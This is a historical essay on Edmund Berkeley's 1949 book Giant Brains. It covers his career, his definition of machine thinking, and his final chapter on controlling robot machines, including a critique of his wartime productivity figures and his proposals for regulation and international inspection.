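# Edmund Berkeley's Giant Brains (1949) on the Dangers and Social Control of Thinking Machines

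## The author, the book and its definition of a thinking machine

*Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think* (1949) is an introduction to computers for general readers by Edmund Callis Berkeley (1909–1988), an American actuary who became a computer consultant. The IEEE Computer Society, in *Edmund C. Berkeley*, calls it the first popularization of computers. Most of the book explains how the machines of the 1940s worked. In the last chapter, "Social Control", Berkeley asks what control society needs over machines that think. He names two dangers, physical harm and unemployment. He proposes public and international control as the remedy and expects prejudice and narrow loyalties to obstruct it.

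### Berkeley's career to 1949

Berkeley graduated from Harvard in 1930, when more than four million Americans were already out of work. He had hoped to be a creative mathematician, but according to Longo (2013), in *On the Procrustean Bed*, his parents urged him to join a large, secure business instead. He became an actuarial clerk at Mutual Life in New York, and in 1934 he moved to the Prudential Insurance Company in Newark. Akera (2007), in *Edmund Berkeley and the Origins of ACM*, describes him in these years as an enthusiast for the New Deal. He believed that mathematicians, using scientific methods, might soon learn to correct an economy that produced too much while leaving people short. He returns to this puzzle at the end of *Giant Brains*, where he treats unemployment as a problem of sharing out abundance.

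In 1942 Berkeley went on active duty with the Navy and worked as a mathematician at its proving ground in Dahlgren, Virginia. In August 1945 the Navy sent him to Howard Aiken's laboratory at Harvard, which housed the Automatic Sequence-Controlled Calculator, or Mark I, one of the first large computers. By his own count, he spent ten months there.

Berkeley went back to Prudential in 1946, and a vice-president, Harry Volk, let him study what recent science could do for the company. He and his small staff analyzed the monthly premium billing, which involved some 11 million records. They estimated that an electronic calculator would save 230,000 man-hours a year, the work of about 115 clerks at 2,000 hours each. The savings would be worth about a quarter of a million dollars a year before the cost of the machine. Berkeley had thus calculated how much labor a machine could save an employer two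 years before he asked in print what would become of people who lost their jobs to machines. Also in 1947, he circulated the notice that led to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the first professional society for computing. By August he had letters of interest from 175 people in 64 organizations. He was the society's first secretary, serving until 1953.

Accounts differ on why Berkeley left Prudential in July 1948. He wrote in a 1955 Harvard class report, quoted by Longo, that a change of vice-presidents had led to a heavy cut in his computer assignment. Akera gives much the same account from Berkeley's 1948 papers, adding that Volk's successor took less interest and that delays in a study contract with two computer builders had strained Berkeley's credibility. The Charles Babbage Institute's guide to his papers, reprinted in SNAC's *Berkeley, Edmund Callis*, and the Computer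 History Museum's *Edmund C. Berkeley papers* instead describe a "hazards project" at Prudential, from which Berkeley concluded that nuclear war was the greatest hazard facing mankind. By their account, he quit because the company then dropped the project and forbade him to work on it even in his own time.

The curtailed assignment is the better-supported explanation, since Akera cites notes and a letter from the weeks around the resignation, while neither guide cites a document for its version. But both accounts may be true. Berkeley wrote in the same class report that he no longer spoke out as freely because of Senator Joseph McCarthy and others who promoted guilt by association. That would have been reason enough to leave a quarrel over nuclear war out of the report, and he later campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades. He had also been sketching plans for his own consulting firm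 since December 1946, so he may have needed little further reason to resign.

### The book and the machines in it

The 1946 plan for the consulting firm already included a book on "Giant Brains", with a target of 50,000 copies. Berkeley said he worked on the book for more than seven years, through many changes of plan. He said it grew out of a wish to see people use their knowledge better. He thought that people know enough but cannot get at what they know when they need it, and that machines that handle information could help.

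Berkeley meant the book for everyone and invited readers to skip parts of it. He included no photographs, because a picture of panels and wires shows very little about how a machine works. He reported that, apart from terms he defined, his explanations use fewer than 1,800 different words of two syllables or more. Sugimoto (2013), in *Edmund C. Berkeley as a Popularizer and an Educator of Computers*, finds that his books, articles and electrical kits were aimed at people who wanted to use computers without making them, adult hobbyists, and young students.

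The book opens with chapters on thinking and on language. In the third chapter Berkeley designs a tiny computer called Simon, simple enough for a beginner to follow. Montfort (2007), in *You Can and Must Understand Giant Brains Now!*, notes that Simon could compute only with the numbers 0 to 3, and that a mechanic and two engineering students built a working one in 1950 for about $600. After a chapter on punch-card equipment come five existing machines:

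- the second differential analyzer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which works by measuring quantities and not by counting digits
- Aiken's calculator at Harvard
- ENIAC, the electronic calculator from the University of Pennsylvania
- the general-purpose relay calculator from Bell Laboratories
- the Kalin-Burkhart Logical-Truth Calculator, which works on problems of logic.

ENIAC was the fastest of these machines, at 5,000 additions a second. The Harvard machine could store 72 numbers of 23 digits each, less than a page of print, and perform three operations a second on them.

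Chapter 10 covers designs still in the laboratory. Chapter 11 is about what the machines might do for people, and chapter 12 is about how society may control them. Together they fill 29 of the book's more than 250 pages. Berkeley expected some readers to find chapter 12 out of place in a scientific work and advised them to skip it.

### Why Berkeley says a machine can think

Berkeley begins with how little anyone knew about the brain. Physiologists knew that it contains about 10 billion nerves and that a nerve cell responds either fully or not at all. They could not explain how those cells let a person add 2 and 3, or observe the detailed structure of a living brain at work without hurting or killing the person. Berkeley says that because nobody could define thinking by pointing to the process, we have to define it by describing the behaviour we call thinking.

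Berkeley gives three examples, the first of which is addition. A person who counts 8 places forward from 12 and reaches 20 is thinking, and if we found a horse or a dog that could add and tell us the answer, we would say it could think. An ordinary desk machine adds ten-digit numbers faster than a man, and the Harvard calculator adds two 23-digit numbers in three-tenths of a second.

The next kind of thinking is choice. A traveller at a fork in the road compares the signpost with their destination and goes left or right. Similarly, the Bell Laboratories machine can test whether a number that comes up during a calculation is bigger than 3, and carry out one process if it is and another if it is smaller.

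Berkeley calls the last example the basic operation of all thinking. In people it is called learning and remembering, and in machines it is storing information and referring to it later. Someone looking for 305 Main Street in Kalamazoo uses a map to work out where the house must be. An operator could store the same map in the Bell machine as a long list of blocks, streets and house numbers, and the machine would search for the right block and report it. Berkeley writes that a machine can therefore calculate, conclude and choose, and so it can think.

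Berkeley assumes, without defending it, that if we call a performance thinking in a person, we must call it thinking wherever it occurs. He uses the example of a horse that could add to make this plausible, because we would say the horse was thinking without knowing anything about its nerves. But such a horse would impress us partly because we would expect it to be clever in other ways, and nobody expects that of an adding machine. Berkeley's test is also very easy to pass, since his first example of a machine that adds is a piece of office equipment, which no one had thought of as a brain.

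To distinguish the new machines from earlier ones, Berkeley further defines a mechanical brain as a machine that handles information, transfers it automatically from one part to another, and has flexible control over the sequence of its operations. An adding machine does only the first of these. Berkeley says machines for handling information had existed for more than 2,000 years, but automatic transfer and flexible control made "a deep break with the past". The operator of a mechanical brain translates a whole program into machine language, puts it in and presses the start button. Nobody has to carry results from one part to the next or give fresh instructions every minute. Berkeley compares the machine to a railway with four stations, for input, storage, computing and output. Freight cars carry information between them, and a control tower opens and shuts the gates.

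Contributors to a 2009 discussion among historians of computing found that journalists had been calling calculating machines "brains" since the early 1930s, before Berkeley did. One of them, Thomas Haigh, thought Berkeley's definition mattered more than his title. Haigh knew of no earlier account that presented the computer so broadly, as a machine for processing information of every kind. On his reading, Berkeley could call a computer a brain because both handle information, not because both think. The text fits this reading, since Berkeley's second chapter defines thinking as computing, reasoning and other handling of information, which makes the claim that machines think true almost by definition.

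Berkeley did not claim that machines could do every kind of thinking. No mechanical brain could yet think intuitively, make bright guesses, determine all its own instructions, or perceive and interpret a complex situation outside itself, all of which a fox can do. He saw good reason to believe that machines would one day do most, if not all, of these things.

### Frankel's objection

S. P. Frankel, of the California Institute of Technology, reviewed the book in *Physics Today* in 1950. He found most of the descriptions of machines lucid and accurate, thought little of the social chapters, and complained that Berkeley defended the thesis of his title "only feebly". The thesis, as Frankel put it, is that general-purpose calculators can do enough different things to justify the word "thought". Three examples hardly show that, because a doubter can accept all of them and still say that thinking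 consists mostly of something else.

Frankel pointed to a better argument, which Berkeley had left out. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing had shown that one fairly simple machine, the "universal computer", can solve any computational problem that any machine can solve. Many of the computers in existence or under construction in 1950 were essentially universal in this sense. One might therefore argue, Frankel wrote, that a suitably programmed computer of the day fell short of a human brain only in speed. This argument covers every computation at once, so a doubter cannot ask for one more example. But Turing's result applies to the brain only if everything the brain does is computation, and Frankel did not try to show that it is.

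The meaning of the word "think" matters very little for chapter 12. Berkeley worries there about the robot machine, his name for a machine that thinks joined to a machine that acts. A guided missile that finds its target kills people whether or not its guidance system thinks, and a clerk whose work goes to a calculator is out of a job either way. Berkeley also doubts that robot machines will become dangerous of their own free will. He fears the antisocial people who may get control of them. To raise these concerns, he needs only his definition of a mechanical brain, which describes what the equipment does.

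How many jobs are at risk depends on how many kinds of work computers can take over. Turing's result would have helped Berkeley with that question more than the horse or the signpost, and without it he had to rely on forecasts.

### What the machines might do

Berkeley makes those forecasts in chapter 11. In the first stage of his automatic library, a reader dials "making biscuits" into a catalogue machine, and a screen lists three or four books with recipes. Later the machine supplies a copy of the recipe. Finally, the library issues a program on magnetic tape that runs an automatic cooker in the reader's kitchen. Montfort compares this with Vannevar Bush's essay "As We May Think", which Berkeley lists among his references. Bush had in mind a scholar researching the bow and arrow, while Berkeley's library is for anyone who wants to make biscuits at home.

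The automatic translator, as Berkeley first describes it, is little more than a mechanical phrase book. The user dials in "How much?", presses a button for Swedish, and gets "Hur mycket?" in writing and, if desired, aloud. Later he imagines a general recognizing machine, with microphones and a large memory, that could translate foreign speech into English. It might even work out the rules of dead languages that scholars could not read.

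Berkeley gives more space to the psychological trainer, a machine to help physicians treat neurosis. It would show the patient sound films and ask questions. The patient would answer by pressing buttons marked "Yes", "No", "It depends" and so on, perhaps while holding something like a lie detector. The answers and a program from the physician would determine what came next. If the patient gave inconsistent answers, the machine would return to the subject with different questions. Berkeley thought patients might be franker with a machine, especially if they could look over the record before deciding whether to show it to the physician. He also thought physicians could treat many more people this way.

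The chapter ends by describing a pocket instrument that its owner would talk to in order to store or retrieve information, and that would "guide and advise" them.

Many of these proposals rest on Berkeley's view that people can set standards into machines, just as a householder decides what "warm" means and sets the thermostat to match. A factory manager can decide which order of work is "best" and have the machine draw up the schedule. Even a judgment, he says, is usually just a rule in a case where it is hard to express all the factors. This works well enough when one person has the right to set the standard. But Berkeley also expected machines to settle questions of economics by calculation "instead of by arguments and counting noses", and there people disagree about the standard itself. A machine could calculate how a rise in the price of steel would affect farmers, but it could not decide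 how much farmers ought to bear.

Berkeley thinks the foremost use of mechanical brains is probably the automatic control of other machines, and his tone changes when he discusses it midway through the chapter. He starts with lawnmowers, gas furnaces and driverless tractors that plough fields, then moves on to pilotless aircraft and to missiles that could deliver the mail or bomb a city. He then turns to the automatic factory, which *Fortune* magazine had described in November 1946, where mechanical arms hold the work, automatic lines feed in the material, and information-handling machines run the whole plant. The prospect, he writes, "fills us with concern as well as with amazement". He asks how people will control such machines and what work will be left for them to earn a living, but puts off both questions to chapter 12.

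## The two dangers: physical harm and lost jobs

Berkeley opens chapter 12 with the duties of scientists. He writes that people often find it easier to create a device than to guide it well afterwards, but that a scientist who is loyal to truth has no right to ignore what a discovery may lead to. He is thinking particularly of the atomic scientists, many of whom were trying to make their results useful to humanity. He believes a writer on thinking machines has the same duty, and he calls the control of these machines the most important question in the book. He warns that his conclusions are not final and welcomes controversy about them.

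### Why producing information is not harmless

Berkeley argues that even a machine that only thinks needs control. He says it "dodges the issue" to reply that such a machine handles only information, which is just an arrangement of marks and cannot hurt anyone, because people build these machines only to act on the results. A guided missile, for example, needs a mechanical brain only to reach its target. He therefore spends the chapter on robot machines, which act as well as think.

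This is a good reason to look at what a machine is for, but it applies to more than robot machines. The Army paid for ENIAC to calculate firing tables, which tell gunners how to aim. ENIAC helped to kill people, even though it moved no guns itself and people acted on its results. The calculator that Berkeley had studied at Prudential would have replaced clerks, although it produced only information. Neither is a robot machine by his definition. Berkeley does not keep strictly to that definition himself, since he later counts calculations about atomic explosives among the reasons for concern.

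### *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.*

Berkeley calls Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) perhaps the first study of the consequences of a machine that thinks. In his summary, Victor Frankenstein makes a clever, powerful and very ugly creature and runs away from it. The creature tries for a year or two to earn fair treatment, but people attack it because of its looks, and it becomes bitter. It asks Frankenstein for a mate, and when he cannot bring himself to finish one, the creature causes the deaths of his family and closest friends. Berkeley quotes the bargain it offers: "Do your duty towards me, and I will do mine". He repeats the line later in the chapter to mean that robot machines could bring great advantages if people meet their own responsibilities.

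His other example is Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, or *Rossum's Universal Robots*, first produced in Prague in 1921. The word "robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, meaning compulsory service. In the play, a factory makes artificial workers with intelligence, memory and strength but no feelings. Harry Domin, the general manager, predicts that within ten years the robots will produce so much that goods will have practically no price and nobody will be poor. Ten years later, the factory has begun making some robots that can feel pain. These robots unite all the others against humanity, and together they kill everyone except an architect, Alquist. They spare him on condition that he work to rediscover the lost formula for making robots, according to Literary Hub's *It's Been 100 Years and the Robots Still Haven't Taken Over*.

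Berkeley keeps the warning in both stories that makers may suffer from what they make, but he discards the creatures of flesh and blood and the way the harm comes about. Frankenstein's creature kills because people have treated it cruelly, and Čapek's robots rebel because they think themselves superior. Nobody orders them to do so. Berkeley's own fear is closer to a detail he mentions only in passing, that Domin's factory sells robots to anyone who can pay, for fighting or any other purpose.

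Berkeley also uses Domin's promise when he discusses unemployment, although Čapek's first audiences may not have had job losses in mind. Higbie writes in *Why Do Robots Rebel?* that the play resonated with widespread fears, or hopes, that industrial workers would rebel. Robots in popular images became mostly mechanical over the 1920s and 1930s, as people worried more about automation and mass unemployment. Berkeley's robots, which are made of hardware and take people's jobs, belong to this later tradition.

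### "Free will" and antisocial people

Berkeley says that engineers could already use wheels, motors, wires and electronic tubes to build many kinds of robot machines that were stronger and faster than people. He doubts that such machines will be dangerous by themselves and of their own "free will". But he says the danger to society becomes great as soon as antisocial people have access to the controls.

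He gives no argument for the first of these claims. It was reasonable enough for the machines of 1949, which carried out programs that people had written, but it is weaker for the machines he predicted, which he expected to do most kinds of thinking one day. In chapter 10 he lists, among the new ideas in programming, a machine that computes its own instructions. His example is modest, a program for multiplying two tables of numbers in which most of the orders choose what to multiply or add, but the person who writes it no longer spells out every step.

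Even if Berkeley is right about free will, a machine without a will can still do something nobody wanted, so antisocial people are not the only danger. He reports in earlier chapters that a large calculator "can and does make both constant and intermittent errors". ENIAC had no built-in guarantee of correct results, and running a problem twice could prove only that the machine was consistent. The Bell Laboratories machine checked every step, and he put the chance that it would not let a wrong result out at better than 99.999999999 percent. But he added that the checking could not prevent human mistakes, such as giving the machine the wrong instructions.

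A mistake of this kind in a calculator spoils a table, but in a robot machine it could send a missile to the wrong town. The remedies also differ. The Bell machine stopped when it detected a fault, which is safe for a calculator but not for one of the automatic pilots that Berkeley foresaw in chapter 11. He also thought that machines would be more reliable if they ran unattended, because an operator might do the wrong thing at a critical moment, but the operator of a robot machine might be the only person able to stop it. Berkeley discusses none of this in chapter 12, although the mathematicians Norbert Wiener and Alan Turing both wrote in these years about machines that might go wrong without a malicious user.

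It is harder to say whether the argument covers lawful military use. In ordinary speech, an antisocial person is someone like a criminal or a would-be dictator. An officer who fires a guided missile under lawful orders is neither, though the missile still kills people. Berkeley writes that automatic control of gunfire was an important part of winning the Second World War and would be even more important in any future war, and he does not call the people who used it antisocial.

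Berkeley uses "antisocial" more broadly a few pages later, when he says that most men are often unreasonable and prejudiced and so "often act in antisocial ways". He also counts aggressive war among the results of prejudice. If he means the word in this broader sense, his argument covers much of what governments do with weapons, though perhaps not a war of defense. But then excluding a few criminals would not keep the controls away from antisocial people, because the people with access are likely to be antisocial some of the time too.

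### Why Berkeley sees no escape

Berkeley says many people would like to escape from all this to an earlier and simpler life. He quotes Victor Frankenstein, who ends up envying the man who "believes his native town to be the world". Berkeley gives three reasons why escape is impossible.

First, people probably could not stop the flood of new technical knowledge even if they wanted to. Weapons already existed that could kill most of the people on earth in a day or two, and scientists had used mechanical brains to solve problems about atomic explosives and guided missiles.

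There is also nowhere to hide, because an aircraft flying at 300 miles an hour can reach any place on earth from any other in less than 48 hours. The longest such journey is about 12,500 miles, which takes a little under 42 hours. Planes of the time already flew faster than this, and rockets went two or three times as fast.

Finally, Berkeley says that we cannot trust to luck. Frankenstein and Domin both suffered the full consequences of what they did, and the fossil record is full of species that flourished and then died out, such as the dinosaurs. In his own day, insects and fungi seemed fitter to survive than people, and scientists had failed to save North America's chestnut trees from blight.

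Montfort calls the chapter "overly wide-ranging", and this passage is probably a fair example. Frankenstein and Domin are fictional, and the dinosaurs' extinction had nothing to do with inventions. The point about distance is true of aircraft and rockets, but a bomber with a human crew can reach a distant city without a mechanical brain. The argument about knowledge is the best of the three. It shows that people cannot count on forgetting how to make robot machines, although they might still decide not to build a particular kind. The argument is enough for Berkeley's purpose, because such a decision would itself be a form of social control.

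### Unemployment

Berkeley introduces the second danger, lost jobs, with a vending machine, a "robot salesman" that the magazine *Modern Industry* had shown in February 1947. It held 96 books and sold any of 15 titles for a quarter. He asks whether readers can feel the breath of the robot salesman, workman or engineer on the back of their necks. The example is odd, since the customer selected the book by hand and nothing in the description amounts to a mechanical brain.

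His main argument is that when a firm combines automatic producing machinery with automatic controlling machinery, it saves a vast amount of labor, and technological unemployment rises. In extreme cases a factory might have almost nobody in it, like a hydroelectric plant that needs only one watchman. More often, he expects, factories, mines and farms will still need workers, but far fewer. He says this will be the same kind of unemployment that earlier machines caused, but there will probably be considerably more of it.

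Two questions then "hang like swords" over people: what an employee can do when a robot machine makes his years of acquired skill worthless, and who will buy a businessman's goods if half his customers lose their jobs.

The employee's question and the businessman's question are different problems. A bookkeeper may lose the value of a lifetime's training while the total number of jobs goes up, so the employee's question is serious even without mass unemployment. The businessman's question arises only if people who lose their jobs do not find others and nobody else spends the money the firm saved on wages. Berkeley goes straight from labor saved to jobs lost and does not discuss whether cheaper goods might sell in larger quantities or whether the workers might move to other industries.

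### The production figures for 1939 and 1943

Berkeley gives only one set of national figures. In 1939, 45 million people were employed in the United States and the index of industrial production was 109 (the 1935–39 average is 100). In 1943, 52.5 million were employed and the index was 239. By these figures, production rose by about 119 percent while employment rose by about 17 percent, so production per worker rose by about 88 percent.

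If output per worker rose that much, employers could have produced everything they made in 1939 with about 24 million people instead of 45 million. That is close to the businessman's nightmare of half his customers out of work. But output more than doubled, and employers needed 7.5 million more people. The effect on jobs therefore depends on how much demand grows as well as on how much labor the machines save.

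The 88 percent figure is unsound, however, because the two series cover different things. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1935 to date* gives 45.75 million civilians at work in 1939 and 54.47 million in 1943, including farm workers. NBER's *Total Employment for United States*, which also covers every sector, gives 44.6 million and 53.1 million. Berkeley's figures are close to both, so he was almost certainly counting all civilian workers. The production index covers only mining and manufacturing, so he was in effect counting farmers, shop assistants and teachers among the workers who produced that output.

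A better comparison uses the hours worked in factories. Moore (1944) reports in *Industrial Materials Output and Total Industrial Production in Peace and War* that the number of factory wage earners rose from 8.2 million in 1939 to 13.9 million in July 1943, and their average week from 37.7 to 45.2 hours. Total factory hours therefore doubled. Production per hour rose by only about 8 percent, leaving aside the miners, who were few by comparison.

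| Measure | 1939 | 1943 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production index (Berkeley) | 109 | 239 | +119% |
| People employed (Berkeley) | 45 million | 52.5 million | +17% |
| Index per person employed, 1939 = 100 | 100 | 188 | +88% |
| Factory hours per week (Moore; July for 1943) | 309 million | 628 million | +103% |
| Index per factory hour, 1939 = 100 | 100 | 108 | +8% |

Even the 8 percent is doubtful. Factories had switched from cars and washing machines to tanks and guns, and the Federal Reserve Board, which compiled the index, had no good way to compare the two. For many industries, it estimated output from hours worked, adjusted upward for an assumed gain in productivity. By mid-1943, according to Moore, such estimates made up more than half of the index by weight. Dividing the index by labor therefore reproduces, in large part, what the statisticians assumed. The index for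 July 1943 was 205 in the Board's earlier version and 239 in the revised one. On the earlier version, production per factory hour fell by about 7 percent.

Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, calls it "obviously questionable" to estimate productivity from this index. He argues that manufacturing became less efficient during the war because firms had to switch suddenly to unfamiliar products and suffered from shortages. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, estimates that output for a given amount of labor and capital fell by 3.7 percent a year from 1941 to 1944. He names the economist Robert Gordon as a continuing skeptic. But neither view makes the war years a good example of machines replacing workers, because unemployment fell from 17.2 percent in 1939 to 1.9 percent in 1943, according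 to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

Berkeley uses the figures to show that a vast increase in production is "not so impossible as it may seem", not as evidence that machines cause unemployment. They give his claim some support, because an economy with more than nine million people out of work could produce much more once somebody placed the orders. But the extra output came mostly from extra work, and much of it was of no use to households. Field estimates that munitions accounted for roughly 40 percent of manufacturing in 1944.

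Both of Berkeley's questions also had wartime answers that would not work in peacetime. The government bought whatever the factories could make for it, and the military took in many people who might otherwise have been looking for work. The labor force figures in the *Midyear Economic Report of the President* (1947) imply that almost nine million Americans were in the armed forces in 1943. In peacetime, somebody else would have to buy the goods, so Berkeley proposes a rule for sharing the gains from robot machines.

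## Berkeley's proposals for control and the obstacles he saw

This rule is part of a larger scheme. Berkeley says social control has always had an easy side and a hard side. The easy side is what people might plan if they were reasonable and tolerant, and the hard side is what they must arrange because most people often are not. He begins with the easy side, repeating the phrase "if men were reasonable" throughout.

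### The scheme for reasonable people

Berkeley proposes private ownership with public regulation for a great many robot machines. The United States already had this arrangement for railroads, banks, airlines, telephone companies and life insurance, the industry where he had spent most of his career. The aim would be to keep the machines from ever threatening people's safety, though he does not say what the regulators would check.

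He makes an exception for guided missiles and automatic gunfire control, which he thinks already call for "acute public concern". In the United States, the Department of Defense would keep all work on them under close control. An international agency, such as an organ of the United Nations, would oversee these weapons and other dangerous robot machines worldwide. It would answer to a legislature or executive representing everyone on earth.

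The agency would inspect factories. Berkeley reasons that missiles and robot pilots take so much manufacturing skill that inspectors could work out which factories could make them. The agency would also inspect the problems people were solving on giant brains, because these machines could help design weapons of mass destruction.

Inspecting the problems would be much harder than inspecting the factories, because the owner of a mechanical brain can change its work without changing the machine. Physicists from Los Alamos ran hydrogen-bomb calculations on ENIAC in the winter of 1945–46, although the Army had ordered it for firing tables. An inspector who read a program might still not know whether its equations described a bomb or a quarry blast. In 1949 there were so few large computers that the agency could have posted a mathematician at each one, but Berkeley expected such machines to spread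 to libraries and homes.

For unemployment, he proposes to divide the net profits from robot machinery between the people who did most to devise it and society as a whole. The rule would take account of:

- rewards to inventors
- incentives to go on inventing
- adequate assistance to people who lose their jobs to the machines
- lower prices for consumers
- contributions to basic and applied research.

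Berkeley thinks the rule could probably be simpler than some existing tax rules. The rule would help the businessman who fears losing his customers, because people who receive assistance can keep buying. It would also give the displaced employee an income, though it would not make his old skill valuable again.

Berkeley gives no percentages, and these claims would all be paid from the same money. In his Prudential study, the calculator would have saved roughly $2,200 a year for each clerk it replaced. Continuing to pay those clerks in full would have used up the whole saving, leaving nothing to pay for the machine. The rule can therefore work only if most displaced workers soon find other jobs, or if the machines increase output as well as saving labor. Berkeley assumes they will increase output, since he calls unemployment a problem of distributing abundance. He also leaves out the investors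 who pay for the machines, although he expects many machines to be privately owned.

### The atomic-energy models

Berkeley's example of full public control is the US Atomic Energy Commission. Congress created it in 1946 to take over atomic energy from the Army, and put five civilians in charge. Berkeley's plan for missiles departs from this model by giving them to the military. In a 1962 book, two chapters of which were reprinted in his magazine, Computers and People (1976), he praised the atomic scientists for working to put nuclear energy under a civilian agency "instead of under a military agency", a standard his own 1949 proposal fails to meet.

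Civilian control kept atomic weapons out of private hands, but it did not limit their number. The commission also built the country's bombs, and the American stockpile grew from roughly 170 in 1949 to more than 18,000 in 1960.

Berkeley's agency resembles the international plans of 1946, though Chapter 12 does not mention them. In March of that year, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson published a report by a group of advisers led by David Lilienthal. The advisers thought that inspection alone would fail, because a country could use the same materials and plants for peaceful power or for bombs. They wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants, leaving the safer work to individual countries.

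Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. He added punishments for violators that no great power could veto, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and refused to give up its veto. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The commission reported a deadlock in 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

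The international plan had therefore stalled before *Giant Brains* came out. Berkeley's version was also weaker in one respect, because his agency would "take over inspection and control" but he describes only inspection, which Lilienthal's group had thought insufficient. Missiles also don't depend on one scarce material, like uranium, that an authority could own. Berkeley relies instead on the scarcity of manufacturing skill, which other countries can learn.

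National military control would also get in the way of international inspection. A defense department will want to keep its missile designs secret, but inspectors would need to enter its factories and look at its calculations. Military control and inspection can coexist if governments agree on narrow terms. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union banned their intermediate-range land-based missiles, and each agreed to let the other station inspectors at one of its missile plants, while both kept their other missiles under military control. But those inspectors were checking for banned missiles, which is much easier than finding out what a computer is calculating.

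### Ignorance, prejudice and a narrow point of view

Berkeley admits that his scheme seems "glaringly impractical", because people are unreasonable most of the time. He sees one small obstacle, ignorance, and two big ones, prejudice and a narrow point of view.

Berkeley expects ignorance to decline steadily because people want knowledge and science keeps supplying it. As evidence that people want it, he cites the growth of articles and the decline of essays in magazines. This is thin evidence, and new technology also adds to what people do not know. But he has a good reason to treat ignorance as a smaller problem than prejudice, since he thinks prejudiced people do not believe the information they are given.

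Berkeley defines prejudice as a strongly held attitude that comes before judgment. It is hard to detect because it seems like the most natural attitude in the world to the person who has it. He suggests testing a statement by comparing it with the scientific view, but he points out that Germany, one of the most scientific countries, became one of the most prejudiced between 1933 and 1939. Some German scientists supported the Nazis' racial doctrines, so a German who asked them for the scientific view could have come away more prejudiced than before.

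Berkeley calls prejudice an infectious disease of the mind. It starts when someone lacks something he deeply needs, such as affection, food or opportunity, and becomes resentful. If he cannot express his resentment reasonably, and others offer him false outlets such as myths to believe or people to hurt, he breaks out in prejudices "as if they were measles". To cure him, someone must befriend him, win his trust and encourage him to pour out his hatreds. The helper asks questions without criticizing, until the patient sees through his prejudices and drops them.

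This cure for prejudice might work with a willing friend, but it would be very slow for a whole society. If it took 50 hours per person, treating the roughly 100 million adults then in the United States would take five billion hours, or a year's full-time work for 2.5 million people. These helpers would have to be free of prejudice themselves, and the people who most needed treatment might refuse it. The psychological trainer from chapter 11 could have saved some of the helpers' time, but Berkeley does not mention it here.

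Berkeley's comparison of prejudice with disease suggests a better approach. Health officials control infections largely by preventing them, with measures such as clean water and vaccination. If deprivation causes prejudice, then mass unemployment will produce more of it, and assistance to displaced workers will help prevent it. The profit-sharing rule would then both relieve hardship and reduce prejudice, one of the main obstacles to control. Berkeley does not draw this conclusion. He also offers no evidence for his theory, which explains the prejudices of comfortable people only if they caught them from others.

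The last obstacle is a narrow point of view. A two-year-old grabs any toy he sees, out of pure self-interest. As people grow up, their loyalties expand to family, neighborhood, community and nation, but most people stop at some stage. Robot machines are a problem for every country, so Berkeley says we need a social point of view, a loyalty to human society as a whole. He thinks scientists already have one in their search for objective truth.

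He argues that we owe this loyalty because nearly everything we have, from language to protection against smallpox, comes from countless people of many countries, most of them dead. We are also all blood cousins, since everyone has two parents and therefore a huge number of ancestors. In his view, someone who enjoys this inheritance and gives nothing back is a drone in the hive. This is a good reason to care about foreigners, but it does not settle what an engineer should do when their own government asks for a missile. Scientists are a doubtful exception too, because many of them had just spent the war building weapons for their own countries.

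### The Robot Machine Commission

Berkeley knows of no organized group with both the strength and the vision to solve the problem. A part of the United Nations might have some of the vision, but it lacks the power. He therefore asks individuals and groups everywhere to take on more responsibility, as people tend to do in wartime. He also wants a public body for study, education, advice and "some measure of control". It might combine an Atomic Energy Commission, a Bacterial Defense Commission, a Mental Health Commission and a Robot Machine Commission. Including mental health presumably reflects his view that prejudice is a disease. Once society can guarantee physical safety and adequate employment, he says, people can welcome the robot machine as their deliverer from long, hard chores.

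A Robot Machine Commission that both regulated the machines and educated the public about their benefits could have faced a conflict between those duties. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, after critics complained that it was promoting nuclear power while also regulating its safety.

The bigger difficulty is that the plan seems to need the reasonable people whom Berkeley says are lacking. He promised to discuss what arrangements unreasonable people require, but he mostly proposes ways to make them more reasonable. This objection is weaker for his domestic proposals, because a legislative majority can regulate people who do not want to be regulated. Bank examiners and railroad inspectors exist because bankers and railroad owners sometimes behave badly, and Congress set up the Atomic Energy Commission without first reducing prejudice. No such majority can compel a powerful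 government to join the international agency, and the Soviet Union refused to take part.

Berkeley's best reply is that he does not ask everyone to change. He hopes encouragement and education will lead "a number of people" to see the problem as their own business, and such a minority could press governments to act. He can also answer complaints about missing details with his warning that the conclusions are not final. But he does not explain how this minority would overcome opposition from governments that want the weapons.

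### The locksmith

Berkeley later tested this hope on his own profession. In May 1958, under the pen name Neil Macdonald, he published a parable in the monthly magazine he edited. A stranger asks a locksmith to open a safe, will not say whose it is, and offers good pay and interesting scientific work. The locksmith tells himself that the stranger would only find another locksmith, and agrees to go blindfolded. After several years he opens the safe, then reads in the newspaper that it held a guidance device for flying weapons. The stranger can use it to destroy any city in the world and now demands obedience from everyone.

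Berkeley argued that computer scientists who design missile guidance have the same duty as a locksmith, who must satisfy himself that a customer has a right to open the safe. He cited the Nuremberg trials to show that aggressive war is a crime and that following orders is no excuse. He also suggested some objective tests for judging a country in an arms race: whether it has bases surrounding its rival, whether it is increasing its forces, and whether its economy could stay stable without heavy preparations for war.

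The locksmith example is too simple because the locksmith is blindfolded, while an American engineer working on missile guidance in 1958 knew who the customer was and roughly what the missile was for. Many of these engineers believed that the missiles would prevent a war. Berkeley's tests could not prove them wrong, because a country that fears an attack may also build bases and increase its forces.

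The locksmith's excuse is also stronger than Berkeley allows. Berkeley says nobody can open the safe without the computer scientist. This is true of computer scientists as a group, but an engineer who resigns may simply be replaced, so refusing the work can stop a weapon only if many people refuse together. Berkeley ended the article by calling for a committee of computer scientists, but he wanted it to study their responsibilities, not to organize a refusal.

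He also asked his readers whether computer people should discuss their social responsibility at all. About 250 voted yes and 140 no, according to Computers and People. One opponent wrote that the magazine needed more worthwhile technical articles and that the polemics belonged elsewhere.

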